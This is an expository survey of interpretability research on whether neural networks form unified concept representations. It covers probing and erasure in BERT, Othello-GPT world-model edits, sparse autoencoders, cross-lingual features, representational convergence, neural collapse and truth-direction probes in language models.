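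| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT without the property | BERT without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place...) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
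| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries quite well, but erasing them did not make BERT's predictions worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much BERT depended on a property. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, though, since the researchers erased them only near the output. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than erasing random directions did.

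The first row shows a problem with the method, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden layer destroys almost everything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for grammatical relations and the two kinds of part of speech. With the original erasure method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property itself in two of the three cases.

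A later experiment used a gentler method, which computes the average activity for each category and removes only the directions that separate these averages. For grammatical relations, it removed 41 directions instead of 779. BERT's accuracy fell to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after the removal of 41 random directions. LEACE, another precise method, reduced accuracy to 86.8%. So BERT does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers its accuracy by about 7 to 15 points, far less than the 87 points in the original experiment.

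### Patching and steering

Researchers can also replace a concept instead of erasing it. In patching, they run a network on two inputs and copy some of the hidden activity from one run into the other. If we copy $x$ in network A from the run on three dots into the run on two fingers, the activity in the second run changes from (2, 4) to (3, 4), and the label changes from "two" to "three".

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the hidden activity. Two fingers have a score of −0.5, and moving the activity more than 0.1 to the right changes their label.

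Researchers also used steering to make Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz point out that finding a direction that responded to the bridge would not have been enough to identify the concept, because a direction for bridges or famous landmarks would respond to it too. The direction the researchers used was most active only when the bridge was present, though similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly.

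The steering shows that this direction can control the output. But the steering used far stronger activity than ever occurs in ordinary use, so we also need to try smaller changes, or erase the direction, to learn how much the model normally depends on it.

### Othello-GPT

The most thorough combination of probes and interventions involves Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. A disc may change color several times, so which moves are legal depends on the whole history of the game.

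*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. The network had eight layers with 512 dimensions each. It received the games as lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", with no rules, no picture of the board, and no information that C4 is next to C5.

After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate on the full test set, which included those games, was 0.02%.

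They then trained probes to read the board from the hidden activity. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. As the first section described, linear probes did badly until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours" in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A probe's success or failure is therefore evidence only about the concept it tests.

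### Editing the board

The board could be read out of the network, but the network might not have used it. Li and colleagues tested this by editing the hidden activity to change one disc at a time. Suppose three squares in a row contain a black disc, a white disc and nothing, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would be legal only if it trapped discs in another direction.

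The researchers adjusted the hidden activity in small steps until the probe read the disc as black:

$$h' = h - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}$$

Here $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. They edited five layers in a row because, if they changed only one, the next layer could restore the original disc from other activity.

They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If there were eight legal moves, for example, they looked at its top eight predictions. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included.

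A second test used boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorized what to do on those boards, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from its internal board.

Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding an "empty" direction to remove a disc left an average of 0.02 errors.

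*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven other language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello.

### A board or a collection of local rules?

These edits show that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, but not how it computes one. A person might go through the moves in order and apply the same rule to each. Othello-GPT can't repeat a step for every move like this, because it has only eight layers and a game can last up to 60 moves.

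Later work found many separate rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one hidden unit that becomes active when someone has just played A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs. It then pushes the internal board toward "theirs" on B4, C4 and D4. The rule applies only to those squares and isn't always right, since it ignores the colors of the discs on B4 and C4.

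To find more such rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each hidden unit's activity from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, the answers explained over 70% of the variation in the unit's activity. Many of these units detected a specific pattern that makes a specific move legal.

The researchers then switched off the units for one pattern and checked positions where that pattern alone made a move legal. With the center of the board excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore do what their rules suggest, but in most cases other parts of the network make up for much of the loss.

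The network may not always need the full board, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the network's representation of the board at that stage still reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to combine shortcuts with the board.

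I think the two sides of this dispute are mostly answering different questions. The board can be read out of the network, and the network uses it, whichever rules produce it. But the network doesn't appear to have a single representation of the principle of trapping discs, since it has separate units for that principle in different parts of the board. That resembles what Kumar and colleagues call fracture, except that a transformer has no obvious way to reuse one detector across all the squares at once.

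Small errors also remain. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58, even though the top-ranked move is almost always legal.

The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a version trained on championship games predicted different moves for the same board depending on how the game had reached it. But that version is a weaker example of a perfect classifier. When Li and colleagues trained one on championship games, its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misread 9.4% of the squares.

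### When interventions mislead

An edit can have the expected effect for the wrong reason. Network B, from the first section, uses $x$ to distinguish two dots from three, but $y$ to distinguish two fingers from three. If we copy $x$ from three dots to two fingers, the activity moves to (3, 4) and the label changes to "three", as in network A. But $x$ is 2 for every picture of fingers, so network B never uses it to count them, and no picture produces the activity that the edit created.

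A more deceptive version, sometimes called a subspace illusion, requires three hidden units.

| Unit | Two | Three | Weight in the score for "three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

On real pictures, only unit 3 affects the output. Unit 1 tracks the number, but the output doesn't depend on it, and unit 2 is always zero. Suppose a researcher patches the diagonal direction between units 1 and 2, copying the position along it from a picture of a three to a picture of a two. The activity of these units changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), the score rises from −1 to 3, and the label changes to "three".

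The diagonal direction passes both of the usual tests: a probe can read the number from it, and patching it changes the label. But it plays no part in how the network normally counts. Patching the units separately shows this, since copying unit 1 or unit 2 alone has no effect.

Looking for a whole algorithm in a network raises another problem. Geiger and colleagues use a theory called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if we can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the hidden activity, and changing one of those parts affects the output as the algorithm predicts. If any match is allowed, however complicated, a perfect classifier can pass this test for an algorithm it doesn't use.

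Suppose a network always gives the right answer when comparing two pairs of objects, and an algorithm for the same task first checks whether each pair matches. To set the algorithm's variables to "first pair matches, second pair differs", we choose any input that fits this description and copy all the hidden activity it produces. The network then gives the correct answer for that input, which is also the algorithm's answer. This works for every setting of the variables. It requires only that inputs with different settings produce different hidden activity, and even the raw inputs differ when their settings do.

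Perfect accuracy therefore makes this test easier to pass. Requiring a simple match, such as one direction per variable, prevents the trick but assumes the network's own code is simple.

Even with simple matches, a network may have more than one correct description. Suppose a network receives two objects, $a$ and $b$, each a 0 or a 1, and has to decide whether they differ. Its two hidden units and its score are

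$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = \max(a + b - 1,\, 0), \qquad z = h_1 - 2h_2$$

and it answers "different" if $z$ is above 0.5. We could say that the first unit counts the ones and the second subtracts two if there are two of them. We could also say that the first unit means "at least one", the second means "both", and the network answers "at least one but not both". Whatever combination of their normal values we give the two units, the answer fits both descriptions.

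### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without labels. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$ and tries to reconstruct each hidden activity from just a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each $f_i$ is the strength of one direction and can't be negative. In a common version, training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers call these directions features and try to name each one by looking for what the inputs that activate it have in common.

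The penalty can make an autoencoder split a concept that the network represents with a single direction. In network A, if we measure from two dots, three dots are at (1, 0), two fingers at (0, 4) and three fingers at (1, 4). The autoencoder can describe three fingers with a "three" direction at strength 1 and a "fingers" direction at strength 4, for a total of 5. But a separate "three fingers" direction needs a strength of only $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.1. The penalty therefore favors the extra direction if the autoencoder has room for it, and "three" will appear to have separate representations for dots and fingers, even though network A uses the same direction for both.

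*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same difficulty in language models, where researchers call it feature splitting. An autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on its settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose among the results.

Othello-GPT is a useful test because researchers know what the board should look like. Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features. Later autoencoders did better. Cao and colleagues also tested eight types of autoencoder as part of a method for detecting illegal moves. Given one illegal and one legal move, the method picked out the illegal one 68% of the time using the raw hidden activity and 75% of the time using the best autoencoder. Only some of the eight types improved on the raw activity.

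Williams and colleagues question whether a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the real one. Similarly, one set of features might be better for controlling a model's output and another for detecting deception.

This is a good reason not to worry about how finely an autoencoder divides things. But it doesn't make every fact about a network's internals a matter of choice, and neither does Glukhov's argument about when two models are the same.

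### Controls and new conditions

A sound claim about a representation needs a control for the most likely alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help the model when patched. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. The paper therefore compares each probe with control probes trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, so they must have detected something besides position.

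It also needs an intervention, with a comparison such as the random directions in the BERT experiments. Finally, the result should hold under conditions the researchers did not use to find the representation.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) give an example of all three in *MetaOthello*. They trained single networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color, and the starting position and legal moves also differ. They trained a probe on the ordinary game and used its directions to edit the network's representation of the board in the variant. This worked almost as well as a probe trained on the variant, although the two probes' directions had an average cosine of only about 0.67. The network used one representation of the board for both sets of rules.

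In another variant the rules were the same, but the researchers scrambled the names of the squares, so that "C5" might refer to a corner. The directions for the two games were then almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of 0.03. Rotating the hidden space raised the average to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for the best-fitting rotation of random directions. A single rotation could also convert the hidden activity for one game into activity that produced the right moves in the other, at every layer except the last.

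Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network learned an abstract board that doesn't depend on the names of the squares. The two boards do have the same shape, but a probe trained on one works on the other only after the rotation. By the definition of "unified" in the first section, the network therefore has two matching copies of the board instead of one.

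## Does training lead to one shared representation of each concept?

Training does not reliably give a network a single representation of each concept. Networks with broader training often use more of the same representation across contexts, but the overlap is usually partial and varies by concept. Separately trained networks also tend to represent broadly the same inputs as similar, though the details differ.

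### One concept in different kinds of picture

Besides the change from two to three, Sonthalia and colleagues tested nine others, including dog to horse, young to old and clean to dirty. For each change, they sorted the pictures into groups called regimes. The regimes for numbers were the four forms of picture from the first section, such as digits and fingers, and the regimes for age were faces and hands.

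Since two photographs rarely differ in only one concept, the researchers took equal numbers of twos and threes from a regime and matched each two with a three, keeping the total distance between partners in the hidden space as small as possible. For each pair $k$, the step $\Delta_k$ is the hidden activity for the three minus the hidden activity for the two. Direction consistency (DC) is the average cosine between each step and the mean of all the other steps, $\bar{\Delta}_{-k}$:

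$$\text{DC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos\left(\Delta_k,\ \bar{\Delta}_{-k}\right)$$

To see whether a direction carries over, they compared the mean step from one regime with the individual steps in another. They judged all these scores against steps between random pairs of pictures. With $m$ regimes there are $m(m-1)$ comparisons, since each pair of regimes counts in both directions, and the fragmentation score is the share that do no better than chance:

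$$F = \frac{\text{comparisons no better than chance}}{m(m-1)}$$

By this measure, "three" is not fragmented at all in network A from the first section, and completely fragmented in network B.

For "two to three", the vision transformer trained on labeled images scored 0.67 (the 8 failures in 12 mentioned earlier) and CLIP scored 0. For "clean to dirty", they scored 0.92 and 0.08. Here are some of the results for all 46 networks.

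| Change | Direction detectable within a regime | Direction detectable across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

A concept with ten regimes contributes 90 comparisons per network, while age contributes only two, so the overall figure of 52.2% doesn't mean that networks have one shared representation for each of half their concepts.

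Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that objects and age do well because the visual cue stays the same. A horse has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and both faces and hands get wrinkles, but three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no such cue. The shared direction for age may therefore represent wrinkles rather than age.

### How strong are the shared directions?

Beating chance is easy in a large hidden space. With 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so an average of 0.08 over 100 pairs can be statistically distinguishable from chance. CLIP scores 0.08 when the direction for fingers is tested on dots. At that cosine, the shared direction accounts for only 0.08², or less than 1%, of a step's squared length, so the step goes almost entirely in other directions.

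The mean step within a regime is also the average three minus the average two, no matter how the researchers match the pictures. Any consistent difference between the two groups, such as lighting or background, can therefore produce a direction. A concept can also fail the test even if it has a shared direction, because seven of the ten concepts had only 30 pictures of each kind per regime, and concepts with more regimes had to pass a stricter threshold.

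Networks with more consistent directions within regimes also tended to have more consistent directions across them. The rank correlation was positive for every concept, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89, where 1 would mean the networks ranked in the same order on both measures. We should expect some correlation anyway, because noise in the individual steps lowers both scores.

CLIP's directions for the two regimes are closer together than the supervised transformer's, even after correcting for noise. Dividing the cosine across regimes by the cosine within the target regime roughly cancels the noise. From dots to spheres, this ratio is about 0.11 (0.05/0.46) for the supervised transformer and about 0.40 (0.29/0.72) for CLIP.

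Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are approximate and that their conclusions cover only the concepts they tested. They also looked only at the final layer and made no interventions, so they can't tell whether the networks use these directions. A probe could use a direction from one regime to sort pictures in another, and it did so better in networks with more sharing.

### One concept in different languages

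Translation allows a cleaner comparison, because a sentence and its translation can have the same meaning without sharing any words. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Using data from 23 languages, they also trained probes for grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense, and identified the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. For some concepts, the languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

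Although Llama's training text was mostly English, its probes depended heavily on shared features. Erasing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%, which is close to chance. Erasing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%. These erasures show what the probes relied on, which may differ from what the model uses. But Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the model's translations by adjusting shared features.

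Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku itself uses shared features, and published the work in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. When they suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. With similar interventions, they could replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer without changing the question.

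The sharing had limits. The inserted synonym features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt, and only 10 of the 27 features had enough influence in all three languages to appear in every simplified diagram of the computation. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. English was also the default output, since some shared features had stronger direct effects on English words than on their French or Chinese equivalents.

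Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic describes this as an increase with scale in a summary for general readers. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages. They also found highly similar features across languages, with separate mechanisms for producing words in each language.

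### One operation, several mechanisms

A network can share concepts between contexts and still process them differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes tasks whose rule stayed the same while surface details changed, such as the number of people in a sentence. For each version, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for its behavior on the task. The circuits for different versions had different connections, and a circuit for one version often failed on another. This suggests that a network can use several mechanisms for one task, although the searches might instead have found different parts of one large mechanism.

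Claude 3.5 Haiku splits addition into parts, but it reuses at least one of them outside arithmetic problems. It combines a rough estimate of the sum with other clues, including the exact last digit. Researchers found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

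The model divides a sum into several parts, but it reuses at least one of them in very different contexts, which is evidence against fracture.

### Do different networks converge?

A network could have a single representation of "three" that differs from every other network's, so agreement between networks has to be shown separately. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. Pictures and texts are compared to shadows of the same world.

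Two networks may have different numbers of hidden units, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbors instead of coordinates. They gave vision networks pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item $i$, they found the $k$ nearest neighbors in each network, $N_k(i)$ and $N'_k(i)$, and averaged the share that the two lists had in common:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

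Suppose the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lion include a tiger and a leopard. If the captions of those two pictures are also among the ten nearest to the lion's caption, and no other pictures and captions match, the lion scores 0.2, or two out of ten.

Better language models generally scored higher on similarity to vision networks. Among 78 vision networks compared separately, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. But the best score between vision and language was only 0.16, so the networks agreed on fewer than two neighbors in ten. Chance is about 0.01 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

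"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Every new task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that has to do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favors simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks, and this would rule out needlessly complicated representations.

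Huh and colleagues also work out where one idealized kind of training would lead. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the similarity of their representations equal to a quantity called pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + c$$

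If two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log 4. If every event in the world corresponded to exactly one picture and one sentence, pictures would occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so networks trained on the pictures would learn the same similarities as networks trained on the sentences.

Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and a photograph can't easily convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues also limit their argument to systems trained for many tasks, because a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts. The hypothesis therefore gives little reason to expect classifiers trained for a single narrow task to converge, however accurate they are.

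### Measuring convergence again

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) studies CKA, a common score that compares two networks' similarity matrices. For a fixed number of inputs, CKA rises as the networks get wider, even if their activity is random and unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks offer more pairs to choose from.

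To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and then repeated the whole comparison many times. If $c$ is the score that about 5% of these comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if $c$ is 0.4. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' performance from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbor score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge only on which inputs are near each other. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

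*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the neighbor score measured only coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be one of the few other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their matches differ even though both are reasonable.

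As Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the ten-neighbor score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or about one shared neighbor for every 12 pictures. That is still thousands of times the score expected by chance, but identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so collection size alone doesn't explain the drop.

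Agreement between vision and language networks stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the collection, to 1% of all items. This suggests that the networks agree on broad categories. Longer captions increased the agreement, but it leveled off at 100 to 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision networks.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Agreement with vision leveled off when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, but still rose somewhat when they used two of the original measures of language ability. They kept the vision side fixed, so improving both sides together might give a different result.

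*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that only local relations converge. The study linked all the items in each network's hidden space into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. This measures structure across the whole collection without requiring the distances to match. After the correction for width and depth, more capable models generally agreed more on both neighbors and links.

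Agreement became much weaker when the researchers also compared distances. Each shared link then counted for

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d - \log d'|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d$ and $d'$ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for 0.5 when $\tau$ is 1 and for practically nothing when $\tau$ is 0.01. At the strictest setting, 0.0001, even a 1% difference reduces the weight almost to zero, so low scores there are unsurprising.

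*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that these studies use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. Yao and colleagues argue that we can't judge the hypothesis until its defenders specify which differences between representations count. If any linear map is allowed, convergence can be trivial, because a linear map can usually turn one arrangement of 1,024 items into any other when there are at least 1,024 hidden dimensions. If all distances have to match, networks with different designs will generally fail the test.

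None of these scores tests whether a network has a unified concept. In both network A and network B, the nearest neighbor of two dots is three dots, and the nearest neighbor of two fingers is three fingers. Their neighbor score for $k = 1$ is therefore a perfect 1, although only network A has a shared direction for "three". According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similarity scores also cannot determine what a shared state refers to.

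### Neural collapse

If training continues after a classifier labels every training example correctly, the classifier often undergoes what researchers call neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the activations for examples with the same label gather around one point, and the points for different labels spread out until they are all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three labels. With $K$ labels, the cosine between any two of these points, measured from their center, approaches $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three labels and −0.25 for five.

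A network that represents each label as a single point may still lack a unified representation of each concept, because the labels may not correspond to real concepts. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, giving airplanes and dogs the same label, for example. They then trained the image network ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no mistakes on the training images. As expected, the hidden activity collapsed into five clusters.

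Inside each cluster, however, the two original classes still formed separate, smaller clusters. To measure how much information had survived, Yang and colleagues automatically divided each of the five clusters in two, without using the original labels, and trained a linear probe to recognize the resulting ten groups. On test images, the probe identified the original classes with 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

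So the network kept a distinction that its labels did not require, unlike network A, which gave canaries and robins exactly the same activity. Common theories of neural collapse don't account for this because they assume that hidden activity can take any value, regardless of the input.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly split each of the ten original classes in two, producing 20 labels. During training, the hidden activity for the training images first formed ten clusters that matched the original classes. As training continued after the network had fitted every training label, the activity formed 20 clusters that matched the arbitrary labels instead.

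### Does scale or broader training cause the sharing?

Most of the evidence that larger or more broadly trained networks share more is correlational. CLIP differs from the supervised transformer in its training images as well as its use of captions. Captions could plausibly help, because "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" contain the same symbol while the pictures have little in common. But captions aren't always necessary. Sonthalia and colleagues also tested a masked autoencoder, which learns without captions by filling in hidden parts of pictures. For "clean to dirty", its cosines between kitchens and other rooms were about 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for CLIP.

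The evidence about scale has the same weakness, because larger models often also have more training data and newer designs. The comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model can't separate these factors. Koepke and colleagues' results also suggest that language models can get better at reasoning without their representations becoming more similar to those of a fixed vision network.

Changing a single network's training gives better evidence of cause. Huh and colleagues found that further training CLIP networks to classify ImageNet pictures made their representations less similar to those of language models. Training on a narrower task can therefore undo some of the similarity that broader training produced, even though it is meant to improve classification.

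## Do internal representations keep their meaning over time?

A representation that a network shares across many contexts may still change over time. In one language model, a direction separated true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation. Answers about the conversation's topic later switched sides along that direction, while general facts stayed roughly where they were. In mice, the brain cells that code a learned task change over weeks, although the mice perform the task as well as before.

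### The search for a truth direction

Much of the evidence about language models concerns truth. Models sometimes give a false answer in one context and the right one in another. Researchers hoped to detect the false answers by finding a direction in the model's hidden activity that separates true statements from false ones.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for such a direction without using any labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one for each answer, and trained a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. If the two probabilities are $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimizes

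$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term keeps the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001.

Across five models, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall.

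Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used labels, but only for simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They subtracted the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. In the two larger models they tested, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a decoder on only the text of the same comparisons, and it scored 0.49 on the Spanish words, where chance is 0.5, so wording doesn't explain the probes' accuracy.

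Adding the direction to the hidden activity could also make a model label false statements "true". In the model with 13 billion parameters, the best direction closed 85% of the gap between its responses to false and true statements. But a direction that separated likely from unlikely text, with no facts involved, closed 70% of it. True statements about Spanish words are usually also likely text, so an intervention can succeed on them without changing a representation of truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from related properties, such as being commonly believed.

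### What else could the probe be tracking?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested truth probes on sentences containing "not". Probes trained on other topics were 82.6% accurate on scientific facts, but 40.8% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 52.6%.

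The method that uses no labels did no better. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. In the model's last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and sentences with one an average of 0.04, although about half of each kind were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, and because every pair contained one sentence of each kind, the probabilities in each pair still added up to about 1.

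More training data could fix this particular mistake, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is more general. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and those statements also tend to be verifiable, socially acceptable and commonly believed. A probe for any of these properties would score well. Requiring consistency doesn't help, because for any property $P$ and statement $x$,

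$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1$$

"True and commonly believed" therefore passes the same test as "true".

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that failures on negated sentences come more from the language model than from the probe. The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested a 32-layer Llama model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified other sentences of that form as true or false almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. We would expect this if the direction the probe found in those layers tracked whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both forms well.

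### Rewording, harder questions and new kinds of lie

Recent studies usually evaluate truth probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one has an AUC of 0.

Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one. Probes also transferred poorly to harder questions. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The study tested only fairly small models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

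When a probe fails on new statements, the model may still separate true from false, but along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, therefore trained new probes on each altered set of statements. They added typos, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. Across ten models, the new probes generally did worse the more unusual the statements were. This held for both linear and non-linear probes, and even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. The separation itself had weakened, though some altered statements may simply have been harder to understand.

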